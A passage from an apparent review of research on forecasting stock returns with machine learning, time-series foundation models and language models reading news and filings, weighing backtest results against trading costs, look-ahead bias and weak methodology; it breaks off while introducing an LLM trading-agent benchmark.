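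A few small models do much better. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) used an evolutionary search to design small neural networks. Groups of these networks earned a factor-adjusted alpha of 10.0% to 11.2% a year from 2022 to 2024, with t-statistics of 2.6 to 2.8. They stayed profitable until costs reached 10 to 12 times a realistic level, compared with about 5 times for the other neural networks. Over three years, those t-statistics imply an information ratio of about 1.5, high enough to justify a longer test.

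Simple trading rules sometimes do as well as machine learning. In a *QuantCortex* (2026) test on a set of US sector funds, a momentum rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.53 for gradient boosting.

### Pretraining on time series

Tests of time series foundation models can show whether pretraining, which works so well for text, also works for returns. They can show whether patterns learned from other kinds of series carry over to returns, and whether more data or parameters help. These models have an architecture similar to an LLM's, but their inputs and outputs are only numbers, so the tests don't measure how well an LLM understands news or reasons about a company.

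Two well-known examples process numbers differently. Amazon's Chronos divides each value by the average absolute value of the series and rounds the result to one of a fixed set of levels. For a stock that typically moves 1% a day, a 2% rise becomes the level nearest to 2. Chronos then predicts the next level much as an LLM predicts the next word. Google's TimesFM keeps the exact values and normally processes them in blocks of 32.

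Rahimikia and colleagues tested both in the November 2026 version of their study. Their data cover 34 years of daily returns (1990 to 2023) from 94 countries and regions, and the main tests use US stocks from 2001 to 2023. Each model received a stock's last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns and forecast the next day's return. The researchers then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest, with equal weights and daily rebalancing.

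The researchers compared the public models unchanged, the same models fine-tuned on US returns, and smaller versions trained from scratch on US returns alone. They repeated both kinds of training for every test year, using only earlier data. The table gives Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

| Model (parameters) | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days | 512 days, weighted by market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
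| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, unchanged (710 million) | −3.99 | −2.52 | 1.30 | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned (710 million) | −0.80 | −0.25 | 0.07 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, from scratch (46 million) | −0.07 | 2.56 | 4.89 | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, from scratch (20 million) | −1.82 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 3.61 | 0.51 |

General pretraining transferred poorly. With only 5 or 21 days of history, the unchanged Chronos had a strongly negative Sharpe ratio, so its rankings were informative but tended to be backwards. Rahimikia and colleagues think it predicted that recent moves would continue, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. A trader could have profited by betting against the rankings, but only by knowing in advance that they were backwards.

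Fine-tuning removed most of this error but did not produce a useful ranking. None of the fine-tuned versions of Chronos or TimesFM had a Sharpe ratio above 0.07 at any window. The researchers kept the developers' recommended settings, so more careful tuning might have helped. Still, the Chronos model trained from scratch on the same US returns did far better with less than a tenth of the parameters.

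One unchanged model, Toto, came close to CatBoost with a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 at the 512-day window, even though its squared error was more than twice that of always forecasting zero. Its forecasts were badly scaled but still ranked stocks well. The public models' results could include look-ahead because their pretraining data may overlap with the test period, a problem the models trained from scratch don't have.

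### What more data adds

Rahimikia and colleagues then enlarged the training data from 131 million US observations to 445 million worldwide. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio at the 512-day window fell from 6.39 to 4.67. Chronos's rose from 5.42 to 6.04, and TimesFM's fell from 3.61 to 3.30.

Next they added up to 153 monthly characteristics of each company, such as size and profitability, as separate series. This brought the total to 1.7 billion observations and raised TimesFM's result to 7.62, above CatBoost's best at any window. The models still made forecasts from past returns alone, so the characteristics could help only during training.

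Artificial data worked almost as well. When the researchers replaced the characteristics with the same amount of randomly generated curves, TimesFM reached 7.07 and Chronos 6.72. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the amount and variety of the training data rather than from any financial information in it.

These results support pretraining on large, varied data sets that include returns. They give little reason to expect that a bigger general-purpose model will forecast returns better, since the 46-million-parameter Chronos beat the 710-million one. The 7.62 is the best result from 32 combinations of model, training data and window in the main comparison, so part of its lead over CatBoost may be luck.

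The lead also varied by country. At the 512-day window, the TimesFM trained with company characteristics beat a CatBoost trained on worldwide data in India (6.39 against 6.16) and South Korea (0.66 against 0.29). It trailed in Hong Kong, Germany, the UK and Australia, and the two were level in Taiwan. In the US, both conventional and foundation models weakened towards the end of the test period, so the averages since 2001 probably overstate how well any of them could perform now.

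### Why these returns were out of reach

Most of the profit came from small companies. At the 512-day window, CatBoost's portfolio returned 126% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 12.69 among the smallest quarter of US stocks, but only 1.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.16 among the largest quarter. The Chronos model trained from scratch on US returns did better among the largest companies, returning 7.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.82. But that is only about 3 bp a day, so even very low trading costs would erase it in a portfolio that trades daily.

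Some of the small-company profit may not be real. The backtest assumes trades at closing prices, and the closing price of a thinly traded stock depends on whether the day's last trade was a purchase or a sale. For example, dealers might buy a stock at $9.95 and sell it at $10.05. If the last trade is a sale to a dealer on Monday and a purchase from one on Tuesday, the closing price rises by 1% even though neither quote has changed. The backtest would count many such rises as profit for a model that buys after prices fall. Rahimikia and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Nagel in which a daily reversal strategy based on transaction prices had a Sharpe ratio of 8.44.

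The researchers deducted a fixed share of the portfolio every day to show the effect of costs. A charge of 20 bp a day adds up to 50.4% a year, which exceeds CatBoost's 47.0% return. The table shows Sharpe ratios at the 512-day window. The daily charge in the last column is about 21 bp for small companies and 11 bp for large ones.

| Model | No costs | 20 bp a day | 40 bp a day | Charge by company size |
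|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, US returns | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, worldwide returns and company characteristics | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, worldwide returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

The charge applies to every position, including those kept from the day before, so it isn't a direct estimate of trading costs. A charge of 20 bp a day would equal 10 bp per purchase or sale if the portfolio replaced everything each day, or 20 bp if it replaced half. Both rates are plausible for small companies, given Zhang and Zhang's estimates for the Russell 2000. The charges also leave out the fee for borrowing shares to sell short, and small, thinly traded stocks are the hardest to borrow.

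A portfolio that traded less often might keep more of the profit, but Rahimikia and colleagues didn't test one. They use the Sharpe ratios before costs to compare forecasts, which is a reasonable use of them.

### Forecasts for five large companies

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared six pretrained models, used unchanged, with five kinds of neural network trained separately on each stock. The study covered only large companies, namely Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. Every model received 512 days of history and forecast the next 20 daily returns in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026.

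The pretrained models had the lowest error in 8 of 10 tasks (five stocks, with returns calculated in two ways). But the main question was whether they could beat a random walk, which here means forecasting a return of zero every day. The measure was

skill = 1 − (model's average absolute error ÷ random walk's average absolute error)

so a positive skill means the model beat the zero forecast. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin describe the gains as small and sparse. Only two of ten significance tests favoured a model, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Alphabet. If the tests were independent and no model had any skill, at least two would still pass about 9% of the time.

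Even those two results are doubtful. Moirai-2.0's skill on Alphabet was 0.23, which would correspond to an R² of about 40%, while return forecasts rarely have an R² above 5%. The published tables are also inconsistent. On Apple, TimesFM-2.5 has a lower error than Chronos but negative skill, while Chronos has positive skill. That can't happen if both were compared with the same random walk, so the ranking of the models deserves little weight. The study didn't test a trading strategy, and its authors don't claim to have found alpha.

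### Language models and recent returns

An LLM can also forecast from numbers if a prompt lists them as text. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, wrongly predicts that recent returns will continue, as the unchanged Chronos did with short histories.

They first tested it on artificial series, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on people. Each series follows the rule

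next value = ρ × current value + random noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how long a change lasts. At ρ = 0 the past is no help, and the best forecast never changes. After seeing 40 values, the model forecast the next two, then received the next value and forecast again, for 40 rounds. To measure overreaction, Gao and colleagues estimated

forecast error = a + b × change in forecast + noise

where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. A negative b means that the model revises its forecasts too far. At ρ = 0, b was −0.46, so when the model raised a forecast by one point, the outcome fell short by 0.46 points on average. At ρ = 1 it was −0.26. People show the same pattern, with the strongest overreaction where the past matters least.

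In the second test, Qwen3-32B received the last 12 monthly returns of real companies in the S&P 500 and forecast the next one, for 2016 to 2024. Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and may have learned about this period, so the prompts left out company names and dates. If one stock had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the model's forecast for it was about 3.9 points higher. Gao and colleagues cite work by Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), which found the same tendency in ChatGPT-4 and found that telling the model to be fully rational made almost no difference.

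Fine-tuning worked better. Gao and colleagues used Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. For the artificial series, they trained on the best possible forecasts, and b moved close enough to zero to be statistically insignificant at every ρ. For stocks, they trained on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. In the test years, an extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month lowered the fine-tuned model's forecast by 1.2 points. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

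This is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove a bias that prompting can't, but weaker evidence of an edge, because correcting the direction of a forecast doesn't make it accurate enough to trade on. Fine-tuning Chronos removed most of its wrong-way rankings but didn't make it profitable. A ridge regression on the same 12 returns could also learn that last month's winners tend to fall back, with very little computation.

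### A stock-forecasting sandbox

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, gave LLMs more information. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who compared very large models with the historical average.) They built a controlled test environment covering 500 large US companies. For each task, the model used 11 tools to look up prices, technical indicators, rankings and news available by a certain date, then forecast one stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days.

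A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero. One in the right direction scored

100 × 2 × smaller move ÷ (forecast move + actual move)

where both moves are absolute values. If a stock rose 5%, a forecast of 3% earned 75 points and a forecast of 0.5% earned 18.

The researchers tested three frontier models and trained two smaller ones, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. They began the training with 3,631 worked examples. A teacher model that knew the outcomes wrote these examples, and the researchers removed those that revealed later information. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on actual returns. All the training outcomes came from before 2024, and the tests ran from May 2025 to June 2026.

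Over the 396 main test tasks, the trained 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.7, up from 27.4 before training. GLM-5.3 scored 52.4, Claude Fable 5 scored 48.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 45.5, while a simple momentum baseline scored 42.0. All three frontier models beat momentum on average only because of the earlier test periods. The first column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | May 2025–Feb 2026, selected tasks (266) | Mar–Jun 2026, selected tasks (130) | Mar–Jun 2026, all tasks (412) |
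|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B | 54.9 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Momentum | 41.8 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 48.9 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Trained 8B | 47.3 | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.8 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

In the latest period, momentum beat all three frontier models. Memory is the most likely reason their scores fell. They came out between June and August 2026, so their training text may have covered the outcomes of many earlier tasks. Harder markets are a less likely explanation, because momentum's score didn't fall and the two trained models lost only 2 to 3 points between the first and last periods. The trained models can't have memorised the results, because Qwen3 came out before the first test date and their later training used only outcomes from before 2024.

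The last column is the fairest comparison because it covers all 412 candidate tasks from the final period. For the main tests, the researchers kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported what the stock later did. A trader can't select stocks that way, and only 130 of the 412 tasks passed. Without this filter, every score fell by about a third or more. The 30-billion-parameter model still led momentum by nearly 7 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell behind it.

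Much of the gain from training came from better predictions of the size of moves. The 30-billion-parameter model's typical forecast was 18% as large as the actual move before training and 86% as large afterwards. Guo and colleagues attribute 79% of its higher score to better sizes and the rest to better direction. A trader who only ranks stocks would gain nothing from forecasts that were all larger by the same factor. But training did more than rescale the forecasts, since multiplying the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score from 24.0 to only 31.6, compared with 47.0 after training. Removing the news lowered that model's score by only 2.7 points, so most of its performance came from numbers.

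In the sandbox, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on past outcomes beat much more capable ones on tasks it can't have memorised, so such training can matter more than general ability. This doesn't show that an LLM beats conventional machine learning, because the comparison included momentum but not ridge regression or boosted trees trained on the same prices, which are much harder to beat. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure portfolio returns or trading costs, so nobody yet knows whether the 7-point lead would have made money.

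## Historical tests on news and company filings

News added little to the forecasts in the stock-forecasting sandbox, but an LLM should have its clearest advantage with text, because it can capture more of an article's meaning than older methods. The extra detail is worth paying for only if it improves on the forecasts a firm can already make from prices, company accounts and a cheap text model.

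### Four ways to score a headline

*Beyond Sentiment* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the headline "FAA urges airlines to act as wireless carriers plan 5G signal boost". The US aviation regulator was warning airlines about the new signals, and the stock linked to the article fell.

The oldest automatic method uses a word list. A program counts the words on a positive and a negative list and computes

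score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

If "boost" is on the positive list and no other word is on either list, the headline scores 1/12, or about +0.08, which has the wrong sign. General-purpose lists do especially badly on business text because they count routine words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, but *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) points out that such lists still can't handle context or negation.

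FinBERT, which processes words in context, is a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, with extra training on financial sentences that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. It returns a probability for each label, and it rated the FAA headline positive with a probability of 0.94. Zhu and colleagues blame words such as "boost" and "plan" for the high score. FinBERT was trained to recognise the tone of a sentence, which can differ from what the event means for a particular company.

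With embeddings, past returns determine what is good or bad. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, ran each article through a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and averaged its internal numbers over all the tokens. This gives a list of 4,096 numbers, e₁ to e₄₀₉₆, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A ridge regression on past returns then supplies the weights:

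forecast = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + b₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆

If stocks tended to fall after earlier articles about safety warnings, the forecast for the airline will be low.

A researcher can also ask an LLM whether a headline is good or bad for a company's stock price, which requires no data on past returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had ChatGPT label each headline good, bad or neutral, and a trader can code those answers as 1, −1 and 0. The LLM can give the FAA headline a −1 for an airline and a 0 for a phone company, whereas a word list or FinBERT gives both companies the same score.

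### The first results

Attempts to trade on the tone of news are older than computers. In 1933 Alfred Cowles published a study in which he read *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorials and used them to predict the Dow Jones index. In 2007 Paul Tetlock linked pessimistic wording in the media to short-term index returns. *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and alpha discovery* (2026) treats this result as the start of text-based return prediction.

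Lopez-Lira and Tang released the first version of their paper in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's scores predicted subsequent daily returns better than traditional sentiment methods did. Portfolios based on GPT-4 had the highest Sharpe ratios, while BERT and the early models GPT-1 and GPT-2 couldn't forecast returns accurately. Lopez-Lira and Tang concluded that the ability to forecast returns emerges only in complex models.

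A later version used headlines from after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. According to Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, GPT-4's scores predicted both the immediate price reaction and the drift that followed, especially for small stocks and bad news. Small stocks are expensive to trade, and trading on bad news requires short selling, so much of this predictability is hard to turn into profit. The later version also reports that the strategy's returns declined as more investors adopted LLMs.

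Chen, Kelly and Xiu's *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, first posted in the same month, is the founding study of embeddings. According to Li (2024), in *Discussion*, it covered 16 stock markets and news in 13 languages. It compared LLMs from BERT to ChatGPT with three word-based methods: a word list; Word2vec, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence; and SESTM, which learns from past returns which words are good or bad. The LLM representations captured most of what the older text methods could predict and added information to predictors based on past prices.

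Didisheim and colleagues, including Kelly, write that in both founding studies prices took up to a few days to absorb the news, which left sophisticated investors a small but statistically significant profit after trading costs.

Some early results were much better. Kirtac and Germano (2024) used OPT, an open-weight LLM that Meta released in 2022, to score 965,375 US articles from 2010 to 2023. A long–short portfolio based on these scores had a Sharpe ratio of 3.05 after costs of 10 bp, compared with 1.23 for one based on the Loughran–McDonald word list. But OPT predicted the direction of returns with 74.4% accuracy, while good conventional models are right little more than 50% of the time. Most of the articles came out before OPT did, so look-ahead may explain part of the result.

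### Quarterly reports

An LLM's advantage might be larger on long documents than on headlines. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs on 45,964 quarterly reports by US companies from 2001 to 2024. (This team is separate from the QuantBench researchers and from the Wang who built the benchmark of trading agents.) The LLMs read the section in which managers discuss the company's results (median length about 6,500 words) and scored each report from −1 to 1. Some prompts also showed how the company's revenue, earnings, debt and other figures ranked among those of companies that filed on the same date.

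For each day with at least five usable reports, the researchers calculated the RankIC between the scores and the stocks' returns relative to the market, then averaged the daily values. Filings bunch together after the end of each quarter, and the published statistics imply that only about 1,300 days in 24 years qualified.

The strongest comparison covers 2013 to 2024. Qwen3-32B, with no training on these returns, reached a same-day RankIC of 0.1009. A ridge regression on accounting figures and analysts' forecasts reached 0.0714, and adding features from the text raised it only to 0.0735. The researchers refitted both ridge models as new returns came in. On days when both methods could be scored, Qwen3-32B led the ridge model without text features by 0.034 and the one with them by 0.032, each about three standard errors. Over the full period, Qwen3-32B's RankIC from the text alone was 0.071,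 compared with 0.019 for the Loughran–McDonald word list.

The results are good as a test of reading, but a trader couldn't have earned the whole same-day return. Suppose a stock closes at $50.00 on Monday and trades at $50.40 on Tuesday morning when the company files its report. The price jumps to $51.00 within a minute and ends the day at $51.20. Tuesday's return is 2.4%, but someone who read the report and bought at $51.00 made only 0.4%. The first 40 cents of the gain came before the filing and may have followed an earnings press release. If a company files after the close, the study uses the next trading day's return, which also starts from a price set before the filing.

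The following day's return is a fairer test, because it starts from a closing price set after the report became public. With the text and the accounting ranks, Qwen3-32B's RankIC fell from 0.076 on the first day to 0.039 on the second. The second-day figure had a t-statistic of 5.0 and is still a useful signal by the standards of conventional models. When the prompt also included analysts' forecasts, the model's RankIC over the five trading days after the first was 0.036.

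Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with the ridge models only on the same-day return, so it's unclear whether its lead extends to returns that a trader could earn. They also didn't test whether adding its score to the ridge model improves predictions, which is what matters to a firm already running one. The comparison left out boosted trees and FinBERT, which would have been stronger baselines than ridge regression and a word list.

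These results also exclude trading costs, which can be roughly estimated. On the first day, the fifth of companies with the highest scores beat the fifth with the lowest by 0.76%. If this gap shrank in proportion to the RankIC, it would be about 0.39% on the second day. Earning it takes four trades (buying and later selling the high-scoring stocks, and shorting and later buying back the low-scoring ones). These would cost 0.20% in total at 0.05% per trade, or 0.40% at 0.10% per trade, so trading on the second day could be profitable only in stocks that are cheap to trade.

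Memorization is harder to rule out, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training text may have covered the whole test period. When the researchers hid company names, tickers and dates, the second-day RankIC fell from 0.039 to 0.028 but stayed significant. However, they left all other text and numbers in place, and earlier tests of masking found that an LLM can often identify a company from such details. The accounting ranks also have a small timing problem, since a company that filed in the morning could be ranked against figures that another company released that evening.

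Another control suggests that the model used the information it was given. When the researchers gave each company another company's accounting ranks, the second-day RankIC fell to 0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the models showed no clear advantage over professional analysts in forecasting earnings. When they forecast the next quarter's earnings directly, the best of them beat the median analyst only about 40–43% of the time. When they adjusted the analysts' average forecast instead, only one model, Llama-Fin-8B, beat the median analyst more than half the time (52.5%).

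### What text adds to other data

News about a company can repeat information that a conventional model already has. For example, articles about a heavily indebted company often mention its debt. Didisheim and colleagues removed this overlap from 6.7 million Reuters articles published between 1996 and 2022. They averaged the embeddings of each stock's articles over a month, then used 132 standard characteristics, such as size, value and momentum, to predict each of the 4,096 numbers in the averaged embedding. The characteristics explained about 7.7% of the variation. They kept the unexplained part, which they call "pure news".

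They then built a portfolio directly from the embeddings. Let F be a list of 4,096 returns, each from a simple portfolio that holds stocks in proportion to one of the 4,096 numbers. The weights b on these portfolios minimise

Σ (1 − b′F)² + λ Σ b²

with the first sum taken over past months. The first term is small when the combined return is close to the same positive number every month, so it favours returns that are high and steady. The second is the usual ridge penalty. The researchers used only earlier months to choose the weights for each new month.

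Before trading costs, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 with the raw embeddings and 3.1 with pure news. The best portfolio based on a single characteristic had a Sharpe ratio of 1.4. Removing the characteristics lowered average returns slightly but cut volatility by 70%, because the raw portfolio had contained many of the same bets as well-known strategies.

This is the best evidence that text adds to numerical data. The news portfolio, scaled to 10% volatility, had an alpha of 29% a year relative to 13 groups of conventional strategies (t-statistic 12.7). The controls were linear, however, so a boosted-tree model using the same 132 characteristics might already capture some of that alpha.

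The result also holds among larger companies, where the Sharpe ratio was 1.4, compared with 0.9 for the best conventional strategy. Didisheim and colleagues attribute most of the drop from 3.1 to having fewer stocks to spread the risk over, which is the breadth effect in Grinold's law. When they drew random samples of 832 companies, the average number in the large-company group, the ratio was 1.5.

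Prices seem to absorb some kinds of news slowly. After articles with many negative words, such as reports of criminal charges, or many figures, such as profit forecasts, prices tended to keep moving in the direction of the first reaction. They more often reversed after ambiguous or heavily covered news. A fitted regression can learn these differences, but a trader who buys on every "good" label will sometimes buy just before the price falls back.

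Anic, Barbon, Seiz and Zarattini added news to a single numerical signal, momentum. Their original strategy buys the fifth of S&P 500 stocks with the best past returns. According to the asset manager Alpha Architect (2026), GPT-4o mini read the previous day's news about each candidate and scored from 0 to 1 whether it supported continued strong performance. The strategy then used the scores to select and weight stocks. From January 2024 to March 2025, after the model's October 2023 cutoff, the Sharpe ratio was 0.79 without the scores and 1.06 with them. The annual return, after costs of 2 bp per trade, rose from 24% to 30%.

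Fifteen months is too short to confirm a gain of that size. An extra 6 points a year would reach a t-statistic of 2 only if the difference between the two portfolios' returns had an annual volatility below about 3.4%. The researchers also tried 512 settings on earlier data, though they were right to choose among them before the test period. Alpha Architect raises the more serious concern that some of the previous day's news may have come out after the closing prices at which the strategy traded. The study compared the strategy with plain momentum, so FinBERT might have produced the same improvement with much less computation.

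### Larger models and finance training

Didisheim and colleagues repeated their test with six models. The table shows Sharpe ratios for pure news before costs.

| Model | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 |

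Every increase in model size helped, though going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters added less than going from 1.5 billion to 7 billion. BERT's result also qualifies the claim that only complex models can predict returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang's attempt to forecast with BERT failed, but a regression could find useful information in its embeddings.

The natural explanation for the trend is that larger models interpret text better, but there are two others. Larger models produce longer embeddings (768 numbers for BERT and 16,384 for the largest Llama), which gave the regression more features. They can also memorise more, and the Llama models were trained on text written after the test period. To check for look-ahead bias, Didisheim and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on text available at each date. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.63, almost the same as the 1.61 of a version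 trained on text up to 2022. This suggests that look-ahead bias has little effect in small models, but a 405-billion-parameter model can memorise far more.

Size was a poor guide in the filings study. These are the RankICs for models that received the text and the accounting ranks.

| Model | Training | Same day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 0.063 | 0.057 |
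| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Qwen3-8B plus finance | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-8B plus finance | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Fino1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B plus finance | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | General | 0.025 | −0.006 |

Qwen3-8B did best at predicting the next day's return, ahead of Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. This is partly noise. Qwen3-32B's next-day figure has a standard error of about 0.008, so most of the gaps between the Qwen models could be luck. Another reason is that the predictions of a model that reads a report well will tend to match the market's immediate reaction, but the model can predict the next day's return only if the market has missed or exaggerated something.

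As a group, the finance-trained models beat the general models on the same-day return by 0.006 to 0.013 when the prompt included the report, but they had no reliable lead on the next day's return. Weak performers such as Mistral NeMo lower the general models' average, and results were mixed when finance models were compared with the models they were built from. Fino1-14B, for example, trailed Qwen2.5-14B on the same-day return with every type of prompt. Finance training often teaches a model to answer questions about accounts, which doesn't require knowing what other investors have overlooked.

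Direct comparisons with FinBERT are rare, and the clearest one has a serious flaw. Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B fill in six fields for each article, including the type of event, whom it affected and how long the effect would last. XGBoost then used the fields to predict whether the stock would rise the next day. The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of predicted rises that occurred with the share of actual rises that the model predicted. FinBERT's probabilities scored 0.576, Llama's fields 0.450 and the two together 0.600, while random guessing scored 0.488.

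The flaw is in how the study split its data. In each of 1,000 rounds, it drew 41,618 articles at random, allowing repeats, and only then divided them into training and test sets. About 55% of the test articles would therefore have had an exact copy in the training set. FinBERT's three probabilities are precise enough to almost identify an article, so XGBoost could partly memorise what each stock did next. Adding Llama's fields would make articles even easier to identify. A linear model, which can't memorise in this way, scored only 0.230 with the same probabilities. The study also matched news to closing prices by date and deducted no costs. Given these problems, it provides little evidence on whether Llama improves on FinBERT.

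*Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability* (Li, Qiao and Zheng, 2025) uses event features more carefully. An LLM reduces each article to triplets of subject, action and object, so the FAA headline would become "FAA – urges – airlines". It also links different names for the same person or company to a single entry. A neural network then combines the events with information about each stock, because an event such as Donald Trump's election may help oil companies and hurt clean-energy ones.

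Out of sample, the model's daily portfolio returned 10.93% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, and the weekly one returned 5.23% with a ratio of 0.63. Both did much better than portfolios based on sentiment scores or on BERT and FinBERT embeddings. Some of the improvement may come from the new network rather than the LLM's events. The daily portfolio earned only about 4 basis points per trading day, so trading costs could erase its return if its holdings change often.

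Kargarzadeh and colleagues tested four scorers in the same trading system on small US companies in 2025. All four models had training cutoffs before that year. The table shows which scorer produced the highest Sharpe ratio for each of three ways of choosing stocks, after the stated trading cost and another 5 bp of slippage.

| Stocks chosen because of | 20 bp | 50 bp | 100 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market-wide move that the stock had not yet followed | GPT-4o mini (2.51) | GPT-4o mini (2.44) | GPT-4o mini (2.33) |
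| An unusual move in the stock alone | FinBERT (2.10) | Mistral-7B (2.05) | Mistral-7B (1.96) |
| Both kinds of move at once | FinBERT (1.19) | FinBERT (1.12) | FinBERT (1.01) |

FinBERT came first in four of the nine comparisons and GPT-4o mini in three, so the LLM had no consistent advantage. The high Sharpe ratios deserve little trust because each is the best result from up to 144 combinations of scorer, forecasting model, holding period and portfolio rule, all tested on a single year. With so many attempts, luck alone could produce ratios this high. The combinations are related, which makes extreme results by chance less likely, but Kargarzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the best results as stable.

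None of these tests used a frontier model. Didisheim and colleagues say their news licence requires them to keep the articles private, so they ran open-weight models on their own hardware instead of using GPT-5 or Gemini. The upward trend in their table suggests that a frontier model might do better still, but the filings results give no reason to expect that.

### Trading costs and fading returns

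An LLM can beat a cheaper text method and still lose money after trading costs. In Wang's tone test, GPT-5.6 Luna had a RankIC of 0.021, with a t-statistic of 2.5, compared with 0.005 for the word list. Luna's lead is less certain than its own RankIC, because the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the errors in the two figures were independent. The true precision is probably somewhat better, since both methods scored the same headlines. Luna's top-ranked stocks changed so often that a cost of 2.7 bp per purchase or sale would have erased the gain.

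Tone might be too crude a measure, so Wang also had Luna sort headlines into 11 types of event, such as earnings, mergers and legal action, and label each headline as good or bad for the stock. With returns measured from the next open, none of the 22 combinations reached a t-statistic of 2 over one day. Two did over five days. Stocks beat SPY by 0.34% after good earnings news and by 0.51% after good news about their sector, but two successes in 22 attempts are about what chance would produce. Luna's training data may include what happened in 2020 and 2022, the years tested, but that should have improved the results.

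The contrast with the Reuters portfolio is large, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. Wang used labels not fitted to returns, traded a few dozen of the most closely watched companies, and held positions for days. Didisheim and colleagues fitted thousands of weights to past returns, used about 2,200 stocks with news each month, and held positions for a month. Their signal's predictive power halved after a month but remained significant for about a year and a half.

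Trading costs are easier to control when a signal changes slowly. The Reuters portfolio replaced 75% of its positions each month, so it traded $1.50 a month for every dollar it held. At 10 bp per dollar traded, costs come to 1.8% a year. The portfolio earned 4.8% a year on the same basis, so these costs would reduce its Sharpe ratio from 3.1 to roughly 1.9. At 20 bp, which is realistic for many small companies' shares, it would fall to about 0.8. Didisheim and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings over six months gave the best result after costs, because the portfolio traded less while its Sharpe ratio before costs stayed near 3.

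The portfolio's profit also shrank. Its Sharpe ratio, measured over five-year periods, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 by the end of 2022. Didisheim and colleagues think asset managers had begun to use language models on the same news. Lopez-Lira and Tang also report a decline, which fits this explanation. The data from Didisheim and colleagues end a month after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how much profit remained once everyone had access to such models.

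Even a correct reading of the news can lead to the wrong trade. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people bet on the S&P 500 after seeing the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page. They got the direction right only 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. The market's response to the same kind of news can also change. A strong jobs report may lift stocks when investors fear a recession and depress them when investors fear higher interest rates, so an LLM's "good" label can precede gains one year and losses the next. A firm can re-estimate the link between labels and returns, but when a signal is this weak, the link may change again before the firm has enough data to measure it.

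## Controlled experiments on language models as traders

In most of the news tests, a fixed rule turned each score into a trade. An LLM trading agent also decides how much to buy, when to sell and how much cash to keep, so it can beat the market in a bad year by holding little stock.

### From prompt to filled order

In Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, each weekly decision takes one LLM call. The prompt includes data on the market, the portfolio and the 56 stocks, as well as a label for the state of the market, from "risk-on" to "risk-off". It also shows each stock's headlines alongside a news score that a program calculates with a word list.

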